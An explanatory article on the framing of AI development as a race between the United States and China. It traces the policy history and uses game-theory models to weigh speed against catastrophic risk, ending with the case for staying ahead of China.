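# The AI Race Between the United States and China, and the Objection That the Public Never Consented

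## The race framing and how it took hold

Race framing describes the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest that one country wins and another loses. The contestants are nearly always the United States and China. In July 2025, the White House opened an official strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, with this framing. Under the heading "Winning the Race", the plan begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The White House predicted that the country with the biggest AI "ecosystem" would set global AI standards and benefit economically and militarily. It compared the contest to the space race and called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

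President Donald Trump used the race framing on 13 September 2026, when a reporter at his golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026).

Critics object that the public never consented to the race. They argue that a few governments and companies are making decisions that could change everyone's work, safety and freedom without asking people whether they want the technology developed this quickly, or at all.

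### The basic terms

An AI model is a program that learns from large amounts of text, images and other data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in data centres. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American companies competing at or near the frontier include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba.

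Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. They explain that it might arrive soon after AGI because AI systems that are good at AI research could help build better systems, which would be better still at building the next ones. If so, the first country to reach AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Not everyone who talks of an AI race means a race toward this goal.

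Since September 2026 the word superintelligence has had a second meaning in Washington. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", and that American government documents would say "super intelligence" instead. The conservative site RedState, which quoted the speech at length in *Trump* (2026), doubted that the new name would stick. A week later Trump signed an executive order making the change, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An American official who now speaks of superintelligence may therefore mean any AI, even an ordinary chatbot, while researchers still use the word for something much more powerful.

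Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to another country. Frontier models need large numbers of these chips, so a government that controls the supply can slow a rival down. The rival can close part of the gap through distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This costs far less than working out how to build the stronger model from scratch. Developers also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

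### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls of 2022

American fears of losing an AI race to China emerged in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the framing by one of its critics. On 20 July that year, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan". Under the plan, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan also set targets for the size of China's core AI industry, which was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

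China's State Council itself called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted the country to build a "first-mover advantage". It also gave domestic reasons for developing AI, including economic growth, an ageing population and better public services, and it wanted AI to remain "safe, reliable, and controllable". It acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, as well as high-end chips.

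People in American technology and defence took notice at once. Transformer cites an article in *The Atlantic* that the defence contractor Booz Allen sponsored with CSIS, a Washington think tank. The article described the United States as on the verge of a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

The next landmark came in March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, security professionals and executives, published its final report. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they told Americans that their country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wrote that China was already a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications,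 and they took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They also described the rivalry as one of values, pointing to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.

Many of Schmidt and Work's proposals were meant to strengthen the United States at home. They wanted $40 billion in federal money for AI research and development, and perhaps $35 billion more for domestic chipmaking. At the time, a single plant 110 miles across the water from China produced the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips. The commission also recommended tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment, as Transformer notes, and policy changed most in this area over the following year.

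Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, announced a change in US technology policy in a speech on 16 September 2022. The United States had used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in certain key technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said this no longer suited the times and that the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. The older policy had a target that America could meet, but the new one has no end point because any lead could always be larger.

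Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department put this into law with rules that its Bureau of Industry and Security set out in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Sellers now needed a licence to send the most powerful computing chips to China, or to send goods there for use in supercomputers. They also needed one to supply Chinese factories that made advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the calculating, that meant a manufacturing process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer. If a Chinese company owned the factory, the bureau would deny the licence by default. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories develop or produce chips. The rules covered certain chips and goods from other countries too.

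The bureau justified these measures by saying that China uses computing power to build advanced weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its own citizens. Thea Kendler, one of the officials it quoted, mentioned China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, the goal of the 2017 plan. Officials also repeated Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead when they briefed the public on 13 October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

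### AGI as the finish line

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT the month after the chip controls. According to Transformer, senior people in the Biden administration then grew increasingly concerned with AGI. The ideas that AGI was near, that it would come suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance spread in Washington's policy circles. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published widely read arguments for keeping democracies ahead. The chip controls came to look like a way to stop China from reaching AGI first, a larger purpose than the one the Commerce Department had given.

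The idea reached Congress in its boldest form on 19 November 2024, in the *2024 Report to Congress* from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations between the two countries. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the crash effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The commissioners asked Congress to authorise and fund long contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give the things AI depends on a "DX" rating, which would put them at the front of the queue as a national priority. The specific steps they listed did not include a government laboratory on the Manhattan Project model.

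The commissioners define AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Rendall and colleagues require only that AGI perform most tasks as well as the most competent people. The commissioners' definition is therefore much closer to what other writers call superintelligence, and two people who agree that the United States should reach AGI first may mean quite different systems.

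Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, found a "broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China" in Washington and little appetite for regulating the industry.

### From denying chips to spreading technology

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 came close to the best American models of that type, and anyone could download it. Trump took office the same day and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, used R1 to argue against Biden's order. Transformer quotes him as saying that R1 proved how competitive the race was, and that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

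The Action Plan followed on 23 July. Its introduction refers to "competitors" without naming a country, but later chapters name China several times. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarised it as a policy for keeping American supremacy in the race with China. The plan has three "pillars". Under the first, on innovation, federal agencies are to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI regulation when they hand out certain funds. The second covers building data centres, chip factories and power supplies, and the third concerns the rest of the world.

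Besides calling for speed, the White House wanted government experts to test how useful frontier models could be for cyberattacks and for making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

The third part of the plan introduces a new idea of victory. The United States is to export its "full AI technology stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join an American "AI alliance". The White House warned that if the United States fails to meet these countries' demand, they will turn to its rivals. The government's web page *AI Action Plan* lists an executive order on promoting such exports, dated the same day as the plan.

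Transformer describes this as a turn from containment to "diffusion". The Biden administration aimed to keep the means of building advanced AI out of China's hands. Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The two sides disagree because they expect different things of the technology. If AGI is close and its first owner gains a decisive advantage, then every advanced chip that reaches China brings a rival closer to that advantage. Several of Trump's officials did not believe that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea "a distraction". On that view, AI is more like other industries, in which customers and technical standards decide who leads, and America's refusal to sell a chip encourages someone else to make one. Sacks therefore thought it better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than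 for China to have a reason to develop its own. Companies lobbied on both sides.

The White House kept the older aim, however. A page after calling for exports to allies, it wrote that denying "foreign adversaries" access to advanced computing was a matter of national security. It proposed features on chips that would reveal which country they were in, and new controls on the component systems of chip-making machines. Allies were to adopt the same controls, and those that filled the gap with their own sales could face tariffs. The plan thus aimed to spread American technology among allies while keeping the best of it from China, and left some room for argument about which goal should take priority when they conflicted.

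### The position in autumn 2026

Trump made his remark in Ireland one day after Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Associated Press reported that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly agreed with Amodei. Supporters of this approach call it pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

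The president was not persuaded. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but gave no details, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen". When reporters asked if he was minimising the risks, he denied it and said that AI would do more good than harm, "by a lot". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, also wanted "some guardrails", and like Trump he did not want them to make the country lose its advantage.

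Nine days later, at the United Nations, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, reported the speech as a declaration that the United States would keep racing for undisputed leadership. Trump claimed the country was ahead of China "by a lot". He promised to "encourage" the technology, "not rein it in", though he added that the Department of Justice would watch it closely and that law enforcement could step in if necessary. Chinese President Xi Jinping was due at the White House later that month, and AI was a likely subject of the talks.

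### Three claims in one word

Over these nine years the word "race" has come to carry three claims, and a person can accept one of them without the next.

The most basic assumption behind the race framing is that the United States and China are pursuing the same goal and that one country's gain is the other's loss. Both governments have described AI as a field of international competition, but they may not be competing for the same thing. A country that wants to build AGI first and a country that wants to use AI in its factories and hospitals might both say they want to lead the world in AI.

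The existence of a contest doesn't mean it must be won, since many competitions do little harm to whoever comes second. Schmidt and Work drew a similar distinction in 2021. They wanted Americans to "race together with partners" towards discoveries such as vaccines, and to win only where AI sharpened the strategic rivalry with China. How much winning matters depends on what the loser would lose, which could be some export markets, a military balance or, if AGI brings lasting dominance, nearly everything.

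Another claim is that winning justifies fewer rules, faster construction and less time for testing. Someone who thinks the United States must stay ahead can still reject this claim, because a country can also keep its lead by holding its rival back, which is the purpose of the chip controls. Amodei has argued for strict controls on chips for China and has also asked the industry to slow down. Trump, by contrast, told the reporters in Ireland that winning would itself help to deal with the risks.

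The objection about consent does not depend on denying that the race is real, that America must win it or that speed is necessary. Someone could accept all three claims and still ask who had the right to enter the race on everyone else's behalf.

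## What kind of contest this is

People call many kinds of contest races, and advice that suits one kind can be wrong for another. These contests differ in whether there is a finish line, whether one side's gain equals the other's loss, whether a lead lasts, and whether going faster benefits the side that does it.

An ordinary race has a finish line. Only one runner can cross it first, the result is final, and speed helps. The contest to land people on the Moon was roughly this kind of race.

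In an arms race, two states build weapons because each fears the other's. The race has no finish line, because every addition on one side gives the other a reason to add more. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote in a 2023 essay for TIME that both sides spend a great deal and neither gets ahead, yet either would lose if it stopped alone. Relative military power is "zero-sum", meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Overall welfare is not, and *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that both countries can end up worse off even if one gains power over the other.

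Economic competition also goes on indefinitely, but both sides can gain from it, because a good product helps its buyers as well as its maker. Rivalry, the broadest of these terms, is a long-running relationship in which two states treat each other as opponents. It can include a race in one field, trade in another and cooperation in a third.

| | Finish line? | One side's gain the other's loss? | Does a lead last? | Does going faster help the one who does it? |
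|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes, once someone has won | Yes |
| Arms race | No | In relative power, though both can lose overall | Usually not, because the rival responds | Yes, while the rival is building too |
| Economic competition | No | Often not | Sometimes | If the gains exceed the costs |
| Rivalry | No | In some fields | Depends on the field | Depends on the field |

### Chips, models, armies and adoption

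The White House compared AI to the space race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon, because each country keeps adding capabilities and the other keeps copying them. They argue that a military lead could become permanent only if the leader used it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into lasting submission. If officials mean this by winning, Arbel and Tokson want them to say so publicly. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but they see it as similar to a lead in any other global industry. They think the government should weigh it against the downsides of lighter regulation, as it does with medicines or cars.

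Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argues that there is more than one contest. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), published in Foreign Affairs, he distinguishes frontier models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technology that other countries use, and the use of AI in physical systems such as robots, factories and weapons. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. Kahl thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American firms ahead in advanced AI services and Chinese firms ahead in spreading cheaper models and putting AI into machines. Kahl and Mitre had already counted at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025).

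The four tests give different answers for different parts of the contest. Leads in chips last because they depend on factories, huge investments and practical know-how, which are hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few producers have stayed ahead for decades in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest patterns on chips. According to Kahl, American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%. Whether one side's gain is the other's loss depends on what the chips are used for. When Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, Nvidia gained revenue and the buyers gained computing power. That is an ordinary trade unless the computing power later threatens the United States.

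Leads in frontier models are much shorter. Google published the design behind today's language models, the transformer, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up can speed up its rivals too. Rivals also benefit from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' frontier models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate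 of 12 to 14. But outsiders can compare only the models they can use, and a company may have a stronger one it hasn't released.

Arbel and Tokson also doubt that a short lead in models brings lasting profits. Many users switch to whichever model is cheaper or more convenient, and AI products have few of the network effects that make a social network more valuable as more people join. They admit there are strong arguments on both sides.

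Military AI looks more like an arms race, since an army's strength matters mainly relative to its opponent's, but even this description is disputed. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race, although military competition in AI carried risks. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he noted that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence department's budget. He sees a competition over which armed forces can adopt the technology best. Spending is an imperfect measure, because software can change a great deal at little cost. Späth reports in *The Great AI Game* (2026) that 20 people testing the Pentagon's Maven system matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person targeting team from the Iraq War.

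Adoption across the economy is the least like a race. If Chinese hospitals use AI to read scans faster, American patients lose nothing, and they may benefit from what the Chinese hospitals learn. The gains also take years of training and reorganisation. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that the countries that manage this will gain more in the long run than those that merely build the best model. It is also hard to tell who is ahead. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that people can support any story by choosing them carefully.

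Späth disagrees with Arbel and Tokson about the two leading powers. He thinks that AI only appears to be a single contest for most countries, but that for the United States and China it really is "first-past-the-post". But he also finds that freely available models catch up with the frontier within months. A lead of a few months can settle the contest only if something happens in that time that makes catching up impossible.

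### Self-improving AI as a finish line

The usual candidate is AI that improves itself, which might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. It could widen a lead of a few months until the leader was strong enough to stop its rival from following and end the contest. Leopold Aschenbrenner had this in mind in 2024 when he wrote that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes him as an example of the view it opposes.

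Arbel and Tokson answer that the lead would last only if progress became exponential, and they doubt it would. Technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and AI models have needed ever larger multiples of computing power for each further step. Even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait for chips and electricity, where China may have advantages. The rival would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. The Asia Society adds that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

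These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't settle the question. The record of diminishing returns comes mostly from research done by people, so it is weaker evidence about research done by AI. The United States never used its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, so that comparison shows that a lead can lapse if its holder lets it. Someone who believes in the finish line must therefore believe both that self-improvement would open a wide gap and that the winner would be able and willing to keep it open.

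A finish line would make speed more valuable, but a country that hurries might lose control of its own AI system, with disastrous results for both countries. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help weigh that danger against the fear of losing.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the research organisation RAND, developed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if both had stayed silent.

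In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other will, and a rabbit if the other won't. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt rabbits. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither hunter can gain by changing course alone. The prisoner's dilemma, played once, has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both suspects betray each other.

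A promise to slow down means little in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side wants to break it even when it expects the other to keep it. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the promise as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

An example with invented numbers shows how AI could fit either game. Two states each choose to race or to take care. Each values coming first at 100, its rival coming first at 40, and a catastrophe at 0. If they go at the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, it comes first unless there is a catastrophe.

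When both states take care, the chance of catastrophe is 2%. In the other 98% of cases, each state can expect the average of 100 and 40, which is 70, so mutual care is worth 0.98 × 70 = 68.6. The other payoffs depend on how dangerous racing is.

| Risk if one races / both race | Value of rival's win | If the rival takes care: race / take care | If the rival races: race / take care | Best choice |
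|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 30% | 40 | 80 / 68.6 | 49 / 32 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 35% / 50% | 40 | 65 / 68.6 | 35 / 26 | Do what the rival does |
| 50% / 75% | 40 | 50 / 68.6 | 17.5 / 20 | Take care, whatever the rival does |
| 50% / 75% | 0 | 50 / 49 | 12.5 / 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |

With the lowest risks, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states race, and each ends up with 49 when it could have had 68.6. At 35% and 50% it becomes a stag hunt. If a state expects its rival to take care, it should take care too, and each gets 68.6. If it expects its rival to race, it should race, because it gets 35 by racing and only 26 by taking care. At 50% and 75%, racing is so dangerous that a state should take care even if its rival doesn't.

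The last row keeps those very high risks and changes only the value of a rival's victory, from 40 to 0. Losing is now as bad as a catastrophe, and racing is best again. Mutual care is worth only 49, because half the time it ends with the rival in front. An article for the Lowy Institute describes the same reasoning, in which states race despite a high chance of catastrophe if they think defeat would be worse. It calls this "the suicide region", the title of Tan's formal model of two powers trying to pre-empt each other.

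The dispute is about how dangerous it is to rush and how bad it would be if the rival won. People who agree about one can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma because an opponent's superior strength is an immediate threat, while the danger from poorly controlled AI is further off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), say this view is central to the case for racing, and they reject it.

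Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, express the same trade-off in a formula. They call the value of being first *A*, the value of being second *B*, and the cost of the added danger *c*. A careful country facing a racing one still has some chance, *x*, of being first. Racing against a careful rival therefore raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

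(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.1, the left side is 24. Both countries race if they rate the danger below 24. Above 24, mutual care becomes stable too. In Abraham and colleagues' model, care is never the best response to a racing rival, because they assume that one racer creates as much danger as two. The table's third row depends on the opposite assumption, that a second racer adds to the danger.

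The result also depends on what the careful choice is. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the alternative to racing is building no superintelligence at all, so nobody wins if both sides hold back. A state is willing to hold back with its rival if the chance of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad catastrophe would be. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad a rival's win would be, though fear of that win still gives a state a reason to race if it thinks the other side will cheat. In the table, by contrast, careful states keep developing and one of them eventually comes first. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory might therefore accept a complete halt by both sides but refuse a mutual slowdown.

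In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) gave one state a head start and found four possible situations. In one, both states pause, in another, both race, and in a third, they pause only if they trust each other. In the fourth, "subversion", the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. The researchers found the temptation to race strongest when the two states were almost level, as the Asia Society says American and Chinese models are.

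### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

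A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, measures how bad the team thinks a rival's win would be. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level and one of them trims its own by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it expects to gain *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those victories are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

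*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. This is the Nash equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

In the formula, enmity and extra teams raise the chance of disaster. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, that chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If two teams have half as much enmity, both choose complete safety and the danger disappears. A higher *μ* also lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

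Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, and about 67% whether each team knows only its own or both teams' capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it can be careful only if the second team is well behind. If the two are close, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay in front. With half the enmity, the chance of disaster is zero if teams know no capabilities, about 56% if they know only their own, and about 42% if they know each other's too. Ignorance is safest in every case, while full openness can be better or worse than private knowledge.

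The finding about extra teams also has an exception. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. If skill also matters enough, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. Still, Armstrong and colleagues thought that merging teams and building trust between them would help in most cases.

Later research supports their worry about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects to lose, on average, from reaching AGI. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

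The finding about knowledge is harder to apply to the United States and China, because Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels once and cannot react. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop for good. If the danger is high enough and each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain. But finding out faster can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

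*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also allows firms to slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger appears when the leading system gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, and if it is high, only pacing is, much as in the first three rows of the table. Pacing is harder if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

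The effects of secrecy and openness therefore depend on what a rival learns. A country may cut corners if it learns that it is only just behind, but if it learns that the other side has really slowed down, it may slow down too.

### Racing without being in a race

Katja Grace thinks people often don't ask what kind of game they are playing. In her TIME essay, she argued that AI differs from a classic arms race because "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Whether it makes sense to hurry depends on how much safer a slower pace would be, how far one side's precautions protect everyone, how bad it is to come second, how much danger each extra racer adds, and how the others respond. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because someone else might sprint, and do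 it less carefully.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Chess champions may play fierce chess at an event, but it isn't a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, companies and governments are plainly hurrying to build AI, but that doesn't prove that hurrying serves even their selfish interests. The distinction matters to everyone else because people use the race to justify imposing great risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Both arguments depend on the incentives rewarding speed.

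Grace compares the AI race to several cities, each struggling to drag a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and the fact that other cities are pulling is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse in its own square.

Grace claims only that AI is not *clearly* an arms race. At the lowest risks in the table, racing is in a state's interest. A state must also respond to what its rival does, even if the rival is making a mistake. In the stag hunt, the best reply to a racing rival is to race, although both would be better off if neither did. Grace's distinction is most useful for deciding whether to negotiate, because a state might persuade a mistaken rival that slowing down is in its own interest.

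### What the models leave out

All these models assume that the players weigh danger against reward, and an experiment gives some reason to doubt it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players took about as many risks when the limit was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and they also tended to choose it more when they were behind. The evidence is tentative because the experimenters had not planned the tests that revealed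 these patterns. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt both. Still, if leaders behave like these players, fear of falling behind may lead them to take risks even when the danger is plain.

Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications in their model. In it, the two countries are identical, know the same things and agree about the risks. AGI is certain to arrive, and its arrival is a single event that ends the game. Real countries may disagree about the danger, and the one that comes second may benefit from the first one's work and mistakes. The model also combines the rewards for inventing AI with the rewards for using it, which Kahl wants to keep separate.

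Most of the models also treat each country, or each company, as a single player with one set of interests. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races at once, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A government might want to slow down while its companies want to beat one another. The people who make the decisions may also have more to gain than those who live with the results, so a risk that is worth taking for them may be bad for the public. Grace wrote in TIME that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it can matter a great deal to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune.

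## The argument for staying ahead of China

In the models of the race, speed looks most attractive to a country that would find its rival's victory almost as bad as a catastrophe. Many Americans who want to stay ahead of China hold that view. Their case has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will confer great military and economic power.
2. A country that is ahead can turn its lead into a lasting advantage.
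3. That power is safer with democracies than with the Chinese Communist Party.
4. The United States can keep its lead if it acts now.
5. If the democracies hold back alone, they will hand the lead to China.

If all five premises are true, the United States and its allies should stay ahead and should not slow down on their own. The premises depend on one another. If AI brings great power but leads vanish within months, keeping up matters more than coming first. If a lead would last but China will overtake the United States anyway, hurrying only makes the American defeat come sooner.

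### Three ideas of winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the most dramatic version of this argument in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In one essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagined billions of automated scientists making a century of military progress in less than ten years. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead in weapons technology was in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

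He expected China to compete by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and by stealing American methods, so he wanted AI companies to tighten their security at once. He also wanted a lead for the sake of safety, because a country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could spend six months making sure it controlled its systems. Once China saw that it had lost, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

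Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" the same year, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a threat and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive, much as the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, even the adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark calls the plan a "suicide race" because he thinks AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

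By 2026 Amodei had become more worried about what democracies might do with AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked democracies second among the threats, after the Chinese Communist Party. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he added conditions for joining the coalition. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and put safeguards on their own governments. They would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend each other. He hoped the whole world would eventually join. He also stopped asking the coalition to scale up as fast as it could, and in September he called for a slower pace.

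David Sacks and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, define winning as having the world run on American technology. Customers who build their systems around American chips and software find it costly to switch, and their money pays for the next generation of both. Sacks and Nvidia therefore see China as a customer as well as a rival.

The first two versions support chip controls, because both men expect chips to provide military power within a few years. The third supports chip sales. Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China with a 25% fee, according to CEPA's *Pax Silica*. At the time, his government was asking its partners to coordinate their own export controls. Pablo Chavez, of the Center for a New American Security, said Washington was demanding discipline from the coalition while making exceptions for itself.

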